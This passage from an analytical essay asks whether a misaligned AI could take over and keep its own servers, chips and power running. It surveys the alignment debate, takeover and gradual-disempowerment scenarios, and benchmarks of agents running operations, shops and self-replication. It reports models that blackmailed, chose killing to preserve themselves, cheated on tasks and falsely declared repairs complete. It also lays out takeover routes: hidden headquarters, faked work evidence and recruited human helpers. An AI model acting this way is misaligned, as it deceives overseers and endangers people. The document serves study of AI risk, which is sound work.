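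Asking Mink about its goals might not help, even if it answered honestly. Alexander compares it to a woman who has never heard of opioids and sincerely says she wants normal human things. Inspecting the AI is difficult too. Kraus explains that training sets the billions of numbers that determine a chatbot's behaviour, and nobody can look at 500 billion numbers and tell what the chatbot will do.

An AI with the wrong goal need not be hostile to people. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs did not care about people and used the world's resources for their own ends, people would tend to die as a side effect.

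Yudkowsky considers the lack of a second chance the main source of danger. He writes that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI that could kill everyone. People can learn from the failures of weaker systems, but nobody would survive a failure on that try to correct it. Developers also cannot train an AI by letting it attempt a real takeover and correcting it afterwards, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope the result carries over to dangerous ones.

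He expects that people would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He thinks they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a century in the future. His standard for success is also low, since he would accept a powerful and useful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses spacecraft to show why extensive testing may not be enough. Engineers can only approximate the conditions of a Mars landing until the craft enters the planet's atmosphere, and a mistake at that point can destroy it, as seems to have happened to the Mars Polar Lander. Space agencies can at least launch another probe after such a failure.

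In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reject the idea that there is only one decisive try. They write for Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They quote the book's claim that "ideas and theories can only be tested before the gap", meaning the gap between an AI too weak to kill everyone and one that would succeed if it tried. They question whether the break would be so sharp. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, when they could resist control in some circumstances but not others, and they expect people to see what went wrong and correct it.

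They also point out that OpenAI's language models became far more controllable and better at following instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5. OpenAI released models, found problems and fixed them in later versions, without first discovering a general solution to alignment. Cars, aeroplanes and electricity became safer in the same way. On this view, outages and alignment faults differ less than the feedback argument suggests, because companies would discover both while their models were in use and have commercial reasons to fix them.

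Yudkowsky and Soares answer that gradual progress does not remove the gap. In their analogy, people raise hostile dragons, and how slowly the dragons grow hardly matters because they will act together to kill their keepers once they mature. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows whether slower growth would make dragons safer, since dragons do not exist.

*AGI Ruin* gives a better answer, that some problems may appear only once an AI is dangerous. An AI with no chance of overpowering its developers never faces the choice of whether to do so. Yudkowsky also guesses that deliberate deception might emerge about halfway through the sequence in which alignment problems naturally appear, in which case about half of the problems would arise in systems that had already begun to hide them. Researchers could try to provoke these later problems in weaker systems, but they would have to predict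 which ones to look for.

The disagreement therefore depends on how well an AI with a dangerous goal could hide it. Suppose that one in five advanced AIs has such a goal and that a safe AI passes a set of tests 99% of the time. If a dangerous AI passes 95% of the time, a pass lowers the probability that an AI is dangerous only from 20% to about 19%. If it passes 10% of the time, a pass lowers the probability to about 2.5%. Years of good behaviour are strong evidence of safety if Barnett and colleagues are right about how faults become visible, but weak evidence if Yudkowsky is right about deception.

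Barnett and colleagues argue that the same reasoning would justify suspecting a co-worker who brings homemade biscuits to the office. The co-worker might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. This is a fair warning against treating good behaviour as sinister, but people know from long experience that very few co-workers are poisoners. They have no comparable record for AI systems that could overpower their developers, and the one-in-five figure above could be far too high or far too low.

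The feedback argument also has a weakness when it is applied to upkeep. Companies fix ordinary outages with help from suppliers, repair crews and a public grid. No company tests whether its data centre could run for ten years after everyone else had disappeared, because no customer would pay for such a test. An AI that killed its maintainers would therefore be working in untested conditions, and would face its own first critical try.

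The AI would still be in a better position than humanity, because it could practise beforehand in ordinary jobs and learn from any later failure that did not stop it. People who had permanently lost control could not try again. The feedback argument is therefore convincing about the upkeep that companies need, but less so about an AI running an entire industrial economy alone.

### Alignment faults in 2025 and 2026

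The book's website lists six cases as evidence that AI systems acquire drives their makers did not intend. They come from tests and from public use, and Barnett and colleagues reproduce the list:

- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 engaged in blackmail and scheming, wrote worms (self-spreading malicious programs) and left messages for itself.
- In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, several companies' models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves.
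- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made extreme antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues agree that most of this behaviour is harmful, but reply that it is rare and recognisably human, so it does not support the theory that AI systems have alien drives. That is a good objection to the word "alien", but it matters less for safety, since people have often seized power for human reasons. More importantly, the list contains only cases that somebody noticed, so it cannot include a goal that an AI has hidden successfully. The cases do show that training can produce behaviour the developers did not want, and that some of this behaviour comes to light.

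The evidence from 2026 is mixed in the same way. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. A leading AI company therefore could not make its newest model reliably keep to its instructions. But it found the fault before the public release and held the model back, as critics of the feedback argument would predict.

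Kraus finds it unrealistic that the developers in the book's Sable story do no real safety testing and that hundreds of companies adopt the AI uncritically. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports him. But testing before release can itself do harm. During an evaluation in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

Anthropic reached a more reassuring conclusion about its own model Claude Opus 5.5. Its September 2026 system card, which reports its test results, rated the risk from misalignment as "low". But Anthropic was judging its own product, and nobody claims that this model could defeat humanity, so the rating is little evidence of whether the same methods would work on a model that could.

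AI systems may also help with alignment research, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this will be enough. In passages Kraus quotes, they say people can see a problem without being able to fix it, and that an AI able to discover the right techniques by itself would be too dangerous to trust. They add that people cannot tell which proposed solutions are correct. Kraus thinks it is hard to rule out an AI that is clever enough to offer useful ideas and safe enough not to kill anyone.

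In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers had mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. This supports Kraus on this point, because it is evidence that AI can help fix alignment problems as well as find them. But mitigating a failure does not necessarily remove its cause, and researchers can target only failures that somebody has already identified. The result therefore does not resolve Yudkowsky's worry about problems that first appear in more dangerous systems.

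### Critics who expect alignment to be easier

Barnett and colleagues also dispute the book's explanation of why alignment should be hard. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected humans for having children but produced people who use contraception. They expect AI training to produce unintended goals in the same way. The critics reply that evolution could act only on genes, which contain nothing that a person learns during life. Gradient descent, the usual way to train AI, directly adjusts every number in the model, which they think is more like how a brain learns. A child who grows up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably come to agree, so in that case training does produce the intended values.

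This weakens the comparison with evolution, but it does not show that developers will give an AI the goals they want. Training may shape an AI precisely and still reward the wrong thing. For example, OpenAI unintentionally made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic, although people noticed quickly.

More broadly, the critics complain that the theory makes no testable predictions about existing AI. Yudkowsky and Soares count a chatbot's misbehavior as support, and they attribute good behavior to training that taught it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues are right that a theory compatible with every observation deserves less confidence. But a weak argument for danger is not evidence of safety, and they offer no test of how a much more capable system would behave.

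Other critics take positions between these two. Kraus notes that evolution had no engineers who could pause the process, run tests and make changes. He also doubts that AI systems would need perfect alignment to avoid colluding against people on a large scale. He thinks it is too early for either side to declare victory. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists a short review by the philosopher Will MacAskill among critiques of the book.

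Estimates of the danger are also far apart. Alexander says that Yudkowsky and Soares's institute puts the probability of AI wiping out humanity at around 95% to 99%, while his own estimate of doom is below 25%. The International AI Safety Report 2026, led by Yoshua Bengio, notes that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is. Neither the evidence from current models nor the theoretical arguments can yet settle how hard alignment will be.

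These critics all base their optimism on something other than upkeep. Barnett and colleagues expect companies to find and correct dangerous behaviour long before an AI could win a conflict, and Kraus hopes for better monitoring, tighter security and gradual improvements in safety. In the probability formula, these safeguards lower the chance of a harmful goal or a failure of control, and they could do so even if any AI that won could certainly keep itself running.

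## The case that people would keep the AI running

An AI could take over without knowing how to run a power station if the people who run power stations today kept doing so. Rulers have always depended on other people to maintain their countries. Even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment*. On this view, an AI could get its upkeep done as rulers do, by paying, persuading, deceiving or threatening people. It would not need robots or a chip engineer's tacit knowledge, because the engineer would be working for it. In the formula, U would then be high even for an AI that could do almost no physical work itself.

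### Karnofsky's answer to the question of bodies

Holden Karnofsky set out much of this argument in "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined", a post on Cold Takes. He uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He assumes that AIs want to do this and coordinate with each other, and asks whether they could succeed with only human-level abilities.

Karnofsky first argues that a developer who has just trained an AI already has enough machines to run a great many copies, because training an AI takes far more computing than running it. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. The same computing could run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run 300 million copies for a year, which is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. If each copy needed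 ten times as much computing, the developer could still run 30 million. The copies could also earn money and rent more machines.

The AIs would have no bodies, but Karnofsky argues that they could operate robots and military equipment remotely and recruit people for other work. He compares them to a vast population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation through the internet. People on Earth would have good reason to worry about them.

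People could attack or switch off the few places that housed most of the AIs' servers, so Karnofsky expects the AIs to seek an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and factories. Human allies could buy or rent it with money the AIs had helped them earn. The AIs might win these allies by deceiving or blackmailing them, or by honestly promising to treat them well once AIs were in charge. Because the headquarters would officially belong to people, the authorities might not recognise the danger.

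Karnofsky presents this as a way to avoid shutdown, but it would also solve the upkeep problem for a while. The local utility would supply electricity, technicians would replace broken servers and chip makers would fill orders, as they do for any paying customer. The AIs could also stay on their developer's servers and fake evidence that they were working for the company, so that the company kept them running. In *Import AI 467*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a small prototype of something similar, a computer virus that carries its own AI model. It runs the model on the machines it infects, so their owners supply the power and repairs.

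Open conflict would make it harder for AIs to get people to keep them running. Karnofsky thinks an AI headquarters could become dangerous enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. But governments could still ban the sale of chips and spare parts to it. The AIs would then have to smuggle or extort supplies, or live on their stocks. They could keep generators, fuel and spare servers on the site, but could hardly fit the worldwide industry that makes chips there. The argument that people would keep the AIs running is therefore strongest while people do not know they are working for AIs, or after they have stopped resisting.

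### Control without mass killing

RAND asked how an AI could kill everyone. Existential Risk Observatory replied that those who seize power rarely do it by killing all their subjects. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's 9 million, after which the Netherlands surrendered. The group argues that an AI could gain control with a similar show of strength and cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. For example, it could have a few specialists make a weapon under a false pretext, or order one part of the population to kill another.

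The group also thinks an AI might need little force. It could manipulate the news and social media until people barely resisted, or hire people with money stolen from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. RAND's pathogen scenario assumes that capable robots would have to be widespread, but the group points out that an AI could pay or persuade people to do the work.

Gaining control surely takes far less killing than extinction does, and the survivors could do the upkeep. But the 0.01% figure is weak evidence of how much force an AI would need. It counts the deaths from one bombing and omits the soldiers who had died in the preceding days of fighting. It also leaves out the German army, which was already in the country and ready to occupy it. An AI would need robots or obedient soldiers to do the same. The Dutch could expect most of their people to survive a surrender, whereas people who believed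 an AI meant to kill them all would have less reason to give up.

Other populations have endured much more. German bombing killed more than 40,000 British civilians in 1940 and 1941, a share of the population several times larger than in the Dutch case, but Britain kept fighting. Existential Risk Observatory concedes that someone might call the Dutch resistance less than brave, but says history offers many other examples, without listing them.

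A defeated population that has stopped fighting may still do its jobs slowly or badly. An AI that ruled by fear would need power crews to turn up within days and chip engineers to cooperate for years. Postponing human extinction would at least give it time to replace these workers with machines.

### How many people an AI would need

Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI that needs no people. In her discussion with Lee, she suggests a weaker milestone, an AI population that about a thousand people could sustain. These people would do unskilled physical work, wearing head cameras and earpieces through which the AI told them what to do. The AI would supply all the expertise, so it could use almost anyone to replace a worker who died or refused. Cotra imagines millions of robots doing most of the physical work in this economy, with people filling the gaps, as in highly automated factories where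 someone still picks things up and puts them down.

Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a society of people with earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of people, though he is unsure of the number and at one point allows for hundreds of millions. A robot may do 99% of a job and still need a person nearby for the last 1%, and such jobs are scattered around the world. Someone has to climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables. If a mine in Chile produces something essential, someone has to be at that mine.

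He also argues that if a thousand bodies were enough, the AI would not need people. It could use robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. If he is right, Cotra's milestone would arrive only shortly before full self-sufficiency and would give little extra warning.

Lee doubts that people would put up with such a life, though he admits this is partly a hope. People have often worked for rulers they hated, but they have also rebelled, and they had some bargaining power because their rulers needed their labour.

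The number of people needed to keep an AI running matters because it determines what the AI would have to do to get enough help. Cotra points out that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough for a takeover. Keeping the plan secret would still be difficult if they knew about it. Suppose each person who knew had an independent 1% chance of exposing it. Ten people would have about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of keeping the secret, but a thousand would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance. An AI would therefore have to keep most of its workers from learning the plan before a takeover.

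Afterwards, the AI would need workers more than secrecy. If one person in a thousand were willing to work for it, it would have about 8 million workers worldwide. That would be more than enough for Cotra's milestone but too few for Lee's estimate, and the volunteers might not live near the mines that need them.

The number of workers an AI needs also affects how many people it could kill and still keep running. A thousand workers could live under guard at a few sites on stored food. If Cotra's milestone is possible, an AI could kill nearly everyone and keep a small workforce like this alive until robots replaced it. Tens of millions of workers would need farms, hospitals and transport, so the AI would have to preserve much of the ordinary economy if Lee is right.

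Perhaps nobody will know when the number of people needed to keep the AI running has become dangerously small. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) expects a period in which AIs and robots do most of the work, people do odd tasks, and it is unclear how replaceable those people are.

### Handing over the work willingly

People could also lose control even if no AI plans to take it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. As AI becomes better or cheaper in these roles, firms and states that keep using people will lose out to those that don't.

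In the United States, workers' pay makes up about 60% of national income and consumer spending about 70% of GDP. If AI took over the work, most people would lose their wages and, with them, much of their influence over what the economy produces. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies might become less responsive too. An automated security force might also carry out orders that soldiers and police officers could have refused.

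As a remedy, a government could tax AI profits and pay every citizen an income, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich but have little say over where society goes. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional, involving many AI systems and no single defining event.

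Upkeep is no obstacle on this route, since companies and governments would pay for all of it. They would also automate it to save money. People would gradually lose the protection that comes from being needed, as each employer replaced workers for ordinary business reasons.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical reply, accepts that people may stop earning wages but questions whether they would all lose power. People would still own the companies, land and machines, so they would receive the income, and governments could tax anything the AIs earned. The likely result would be extreme inequality, with a few people holding most of the power. Those few could ask a truthful AI where their decisions were leading, and their small number would make it fairly easy to coordinate. The reply's rough guess, made after a couple of days' study, is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned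 AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

The critic also expects people to understand the problem better as it unfolds, and to have powerful AI to help them solve it. *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, a follow-up to the original paper, lists leaving the problem to future AI among the common ways researchers avoid it. The blogger Zvi writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that he knows of no good solution, and he thinks people would be unlikely to survive long after such a loss of power.

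The critic makes a good case that some people would stay powerful if their AI were well aligned. But who holds power makes little difference to upkeep, since a few rich owners would have as much reason to keep the machines running as a whole society would.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out conflict. They include feedback that makes matters worse, but none that slows things down. He expects people to argue over what AI means, form movements and fight back. This could happen long before the technology is powerful, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. Technicians refusing to maintain data centres would be one example.

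Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, protests and revolution, but mainly as checks that AI would weaken. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but he does not show that resistance would succeed. He presents his historical comparisons as illustrations, not as proof of how AI will develop.

### Human help in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes people willingly handing control to an AI that is deliberately deceiving them. An American company called OpenBrain builds Agent-4, an AI that develops goals of its own. Agent-4 has no need to escape from its data centre and does not try. As long as it appears aligned, people trust it with more and more, including the company's cybersecurity and the design of its successor, Agent-5. Individual copies do not care about being shut down, since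 this happens constantly during research, but as a group they try to preserve themselves and gain influence.

People come close to stopping Agent-4. Researchers find signs that it is working against them, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times. Many members of Congress want to halt AI, and one in five Americans names it as the country's most important problem. But a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, and the evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive.

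In one of the story's two endings, the company slows down and people stay in control. In the other, it races on, and the US government deploys its AI throughout the military. By 2029, according to a passage reproduced in BMann Consulting's *Article*, people realise they are obsolete. Most either go through the motions of their jobs or live on a generous basic income, and a few industries still trade with the robot economy. The AI doesn't kill people until 2030, after a rapid build-up of robots.

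The AI in this ending therefore meets RAND's condition of operating without human maintainers before it attacks. Until then, people provide its power, repairs and chips, and help build the machines that will replace them. The AI's dependence on people delays the killing but gives them no reason to stop cooperating, since they do not know what it is planning.

*AI 2027* is a story, so it shows how human help could remove the barrier but not how likely this is. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland, one of its five authors, says they wanted it to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, but acknowledges that taking a stance on so many details makes a scenario less likely to come true. The story also depends on robots multiplying within a few years. If this took longer, the AI would need people for longer.

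### Catastrophes that need no lasting AI

People could misuse an AI that has no harmful goal of its own. A group that wanted to release a new pathogen might need the AI only while it designed the pathogen and planned the attack. According to RAND's study, a variety of human actors could plausibly carry out such an attack in the future. The group would need working software, computing and power during the planning, but it could pay a cloud company for these, and the company's staff would do the repairs. It would not matter if the chips wore out five years later. A dictator who used AI to stay in power would need all of this, as well as replacement chips, for as long as he ruled, but he would have a whole state to provide it.

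An AI could cause a catastrophe that nobody intended. If an AI monitoring radar falsely reported a missile attack, officials might launch their own missiles within the hour. The AI would need software, power and working equipment only for that hour. Good upkeep would make people safer here, because a software fault or a damaged sensor could cause the false alarm. Upkeep would also matter if hospitals, power grids and food suppliers came to rely on AI and had no substitute, because a long failure of its power or servers could kill many people.

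An AI that did not care about its own survival would have to keep running only until its method could work without it. AI Impacts compared this case to murder-suicide. An AI could deceive people with authority over nuclear weapons or gain control of the weapons systems itself, and RAND treats both as serious risks. In either case, the AI might need working software and power only until the launch. To hunt down the survivors of a pandemic, though, an AI would need electricity, cooling and spare servers for months or years. An AI's chips might wear out while it was producing greenhouse gases, but chip makers would have no reason to stop selling to what looked like an ordinary chemical company.

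## How well AI agents run computer operations and small businesses today

AI agents could most plausibly take over the digital part of upkeep first, since keeping software working and paying bills don't require robots. Researchers have tested agents on this work in some detail.

Companies call much of the software work "site reliability engineering." Engineers watch an online service, work out why it has slowed down or stopped, and repair it without losing data or breaking something else. A large service may be dozens of small programs running on many machines. Engineers often run them with Kubernetes, software that starts the programs and restarts them after a crash. A fault in one program can cause errors in another, so the program that sets off an alarm may not be the faulty one. The tests below use online shops, chat systems and similar services. An AI company's systems would have many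 of the same problems.

### Repairing faults in live systems

Early AI agents ran computer operations badly. *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 102 scenarios, including reliability scenarios modelled on incidents in IBM's own products. The agents resolved 11.4% of the reliability scenarios and did somewhat better on security checks (25.2%) and managing computing costs (25.8%).

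In a typical reliability scenario, Jha and colleagues caused a fault, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a high error rate, and the agent had to clear the alert. But an agent can clear an alert without fixing the fault. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that a program that just kept restarting parts of the system could "solve" 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems this way.

Clark and colleagues, mostly at the University of Illinois, assembled 90 problems, including 34 from ITBench and a similar benchmark called AIOpsLab, and checked whether the agents had really removed each fault. They tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and a specialist agent called Stratus, using the models Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Each agent had 30 minutes to explain what had gone wrong and repair it. Claude Code did best, explaining and repairing the fault in 60.7% of its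 runs. Stratus with Kimi K2.5 did so in 27.4%.

These figures understate how well the agents could keep a system running, because they count only faults that an agent both explained correctly and repaired. For upkeep, a working repair matters more than a correct explanation, at least until the same fault comes back. Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 78.5% of the faults. Agents that had misdiagnosed a fault still repaired it between 22% and 62% of the time, depending on the agent and model. Some recognised a familiar symptom and applied the usual remedy, while others saw that the problem persisted and tried something else.

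Claude Code did worse on unfamiliar faults, diagnosing and repairing only 28.2% of the 13 problems of kinds that older benchmarks lacked, compared with 60.8% of the problems taken from those benchmarks. Thirteen problems are probably too few for a precise figure, because its score on them rose to 48.7% when Clark and colleagues added unrelated disturbances, which should have made the problems harder. In one of the 13 problems, a disk returned occasional errors. Claude Code and Stratus blamed the application's code every time, and neither suggested checking the disk. An AI looking after its own servers would have to recognise signs of failing hardware to know which machine needed replacing, even if someone else did the physical work.

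The newest test, *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, October 2026), has stricter checks. It gave ten agents 20 repair tasks in a workplace chat system, an online shop and a business-management program. Each agent had an hour. Automatic checks then measured for three minutes whether the service stayed fast and free of errors under simulated user requests. They also restarted the service or triggered the fault again to see whether the repair would last. An agent failed if it damaged data or made unauthorized changes.

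Of 3,000 attempts, 1,052 passed, or 35%. The best combination of model and reasoning effort passed 64.3% of the time. The table gives averages across all effort settings.

| Model | Attempts that passed | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | $3.28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | $2.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | $3.99 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39% | $0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | $2.51 |
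| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | $2.30 |
| GLM-5.3 | 31% | $1.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28% | $1.14 |
| Grok 4.7 | 26% | $6.27 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 26% | $1.49 |

The order of the top two could be due to chance, since each agent tried each task only three times per effort setting. Thirteen of the 20 tasks also use the same chat system. To compare agents with people, Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, another benchmark, which covers only databases. Human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of its faults, and the best automated system repaired 17.9%.

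ITBench's 11.4% and Incident-Arena's 64.3% come from different tasks, so the difference between them does not measure progress. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) offers a better comparison over time. Models only have to name the causes of 59 recorded incidents. A model scores zero on an incident if it misses any cause, and it loses marks for wrong suggestions even if it finds them all, so naming the one true cause and one false one scores 50%. When the benchmark came out in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 47%. GPT-5.6 Sol now leads with 56.2%, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*. Diagnosis is improving, but even the best models still often miss a cause or name a false one.

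### Knowing when a repair has worked

Agents often find the right repair and fail anyway. In Incident-Arena, they typically took their first correct action within about three minutes. In 1,638 of the 2,967 attempts with usable records, the agent carried out every step of the reference solution, but only 59% of those attempts passed.

That left 672 failures in which the agent had done everything the solution required. In about half of them, it stopped before the service had recovered, for example while a queue of delayed work was still draining or before duplicate records created by the fault had been cleaned up. In most of the others, the agent broke a safety rule, sometimes by changing a setting again after correcting it. Agents also overlooked faults when there were several. In 595 attempts they made only part of the necessary repair, and in 549 of these they declared the job complete.

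Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, found the same weakness in 310 ITBench runs by three other models. The strongest predictor of failure was an agent wrongly confirming its own success. The weakest model also lost track of its earlier work in 24% of its runs, and sometimes forgot which alerts it was investigating, while the strongest, Gemini 3 Flash, never lost track. As models improve, they may therefore stop forgetting their work sooner than they stop wrongly confirming their success.

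Thinking for longer helped only a little. Eight of the models in Incident-Arena had the same five effort settings, and their combined success rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost of an attempt more than doubled.

A separate checking program might help more. Sebin and colleagues recommend that developers never let a model judge its own work and require evidence, such as a cleared alert, before it can finish. Human engineers use similar checks, and an AI could write them for itself. The AI would still have to choose the right evidence, since cleared alerts misled many of the agents.

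A rogue AI running its own servers could also ignore some of the rules in these tests. In Incident-Arena, 448 of the failures involved a change the agent had no permission to make. Another 340 attempts failed only because the service had not recovered when the agent stopped. If both groups had counted as successes, the pass rate would have risen from 35% to 61%. That estimate is generous, because many of the forbidden changes would not have fixed anything. The rules therefore seem to account for some of the failures but far from all.

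### Many faults at once

Most benchmarks give an agent one problem in a fresh system and stop when it submits an answer, whereas upkeep is continuous. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI agents in network and computer operations, argues that agents can look capable in demonstrations, but that only tests of whole workflows can establish their competence. Keeping a service running for years also means moving it to new machines and redesigning it after failures. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) began *InfraBench* with 12 infrastructure tasks and plan to expand it to between 40 and 60, including redesign after incidents.

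*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested continuous operation. Over an hour, the researchers introduced about sixty faults into an online service at an increasing rate, with an average of about six active at once. They then watched for another half-hour. Nobody told the agent when a fault began. Every two minutes it could read the alerts and its own notes, then had 110 seconds to act. The researchers removed each fault after 4 to 12 minutes and counted a repair only if the agent made it before then.

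An agent earned a third of the credit for a fault if it connected the right alerts to an incident, another third if it also found the cause, and the last third if it then made the repair. The score is the average over all faults, out of 100, so an agent that connected every alert correctly but found no causes would score 33. Attempting a forbidden operation would have halved the score, but no agent attempted one.

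The best of ten methods scored 41.3. Almost all of the credit came from noticing and locating faults, and no method repaired more than 2.4% of them in time. In one run, Claude Code identified the broken service but tried three wrong remedies before finding the right one, too late for the repair to take effect. Some agents made the disruption worse. One increased the amount of disrupted traffic to 150% of what it would have been without intervention, while the best reduced it to 77%.

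An AI would probably do much better than this in ordinary operation. Tian and colleagues deliberately made the load heavy, spent less than $8 on each run and used two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, neither of them among the strongest available. One agent that fully handled none of the faults in the main test handled 6.7% in runs with ten faults and 16.7% in runs with five. The shorter runs differed in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that agents struggle when problems accumulate. A well-run data centre would rarely have sixty faults in an hour, except perhaps after a power cut or an attack, both of which are likely if an AI is fighting people for control.

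A fixed-rule program with no language model came second, with a score of 33.5. An AI would therefore not have to improvise every repair. Engineers have already automated many routine ones, and an AI that took over their servers would inherit their scripts. It would still need its own judgement for faults the engineers had not foreseen.

### Earning money and running a shop

An AI that paid for its own computing would also need an income. Software repairs would be cheap. In Incident-Arena, GPT-6 Astra's attempts cost $3.28 on average and 59% passed, so each successful repair cost about $5.60. Renting servers to run a large model would cost far more.

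Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in business roles, created a simulated vending-machine business called Vending-Bench in 2025. The agent starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But every model failed in some runs. The agent would make a mistake, such as forgetting an order or misreading a delivery date, and rarely recover. These failures were not clearly linked to the model's working memory filling up, so a larger memory alone would probably not prevent them.

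The same year, in Anthropic's Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small, real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, while people did the restocking. It found suppliers and took customers' requests, but it sold some goods below cost, gave discounts too freely and lost money. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models with better tools had run the shop much more successfully, although customers could still talk them into bad decisions.

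Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 could not yet run a vending machine at a profit. She thinks agents do worse than people on long, open-ended projects partly because they are worse at learning on the job and have less flexible long-term memory. Both matter for upkeep, because a technician who has looked after a system for years knows its peculiarities.

More recent trials also went badly. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 received $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as it could. It made nothing in any of four runs. Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco, where it ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. Its staff scheduling mistakes forced the shop to close for three days.

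Many people would also earn nothing if they had only four days to start a business. The shop is stronger evidence, because scheduling staff is routine work. But an AI might instead make money by selling software work. 80,000 Hours also reports that the best models METR tested completed almost all of its software tasks, even some that would take a professional 10 or 20 hours. A person who could do that would easily earn a living. The AI would also need to find customers and persuade them to pay, which requires the kind of self-directed judgement that agents lack, but a human accomplice could do this.

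### Running more than one copy

An AI could protect itself against breakdowns by running copies in several places. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, published RepliBench to measure the skills this would require. RepliBench breaks self-replication into tasks such as obtaining computing power and setting up a working copy. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was tested on 20 groups of tasks, and in 15 of them it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. It had difficulty setting up copies that would keep running reliably, which is the part of self-replication closest to upkeep.

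The institute later reported that success on such component tasks had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. It cautioned that these were tests in controlled settings, and that models would probably not manage the whole process in real conditions. If replication required five consecutive steps, each with an independent 60% chance of success, the whole sequence would work only about 8% of the time. A second attempt at each step would raise this to about 42%, if failed first attempts did no harm and nobody noticed them.

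In November 2024, METR's analysis of "rogue replication" found no decisive barrier that would stop sufficiently capable AI agents from earning money, paying for computing and multiplying outside human control. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's 2026 Frontier Risk Report concluded that agents inside leading AI companies could start small unauthorised deployments but would struggle to keep them going once people investigated.

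Large numbers of agents can already work together for days. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the July incident at Hugging Face. About 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. The incident is weak evidence that agents could maintain themselves, because OpenAI supplied their computing throughout.

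### Reliability over months

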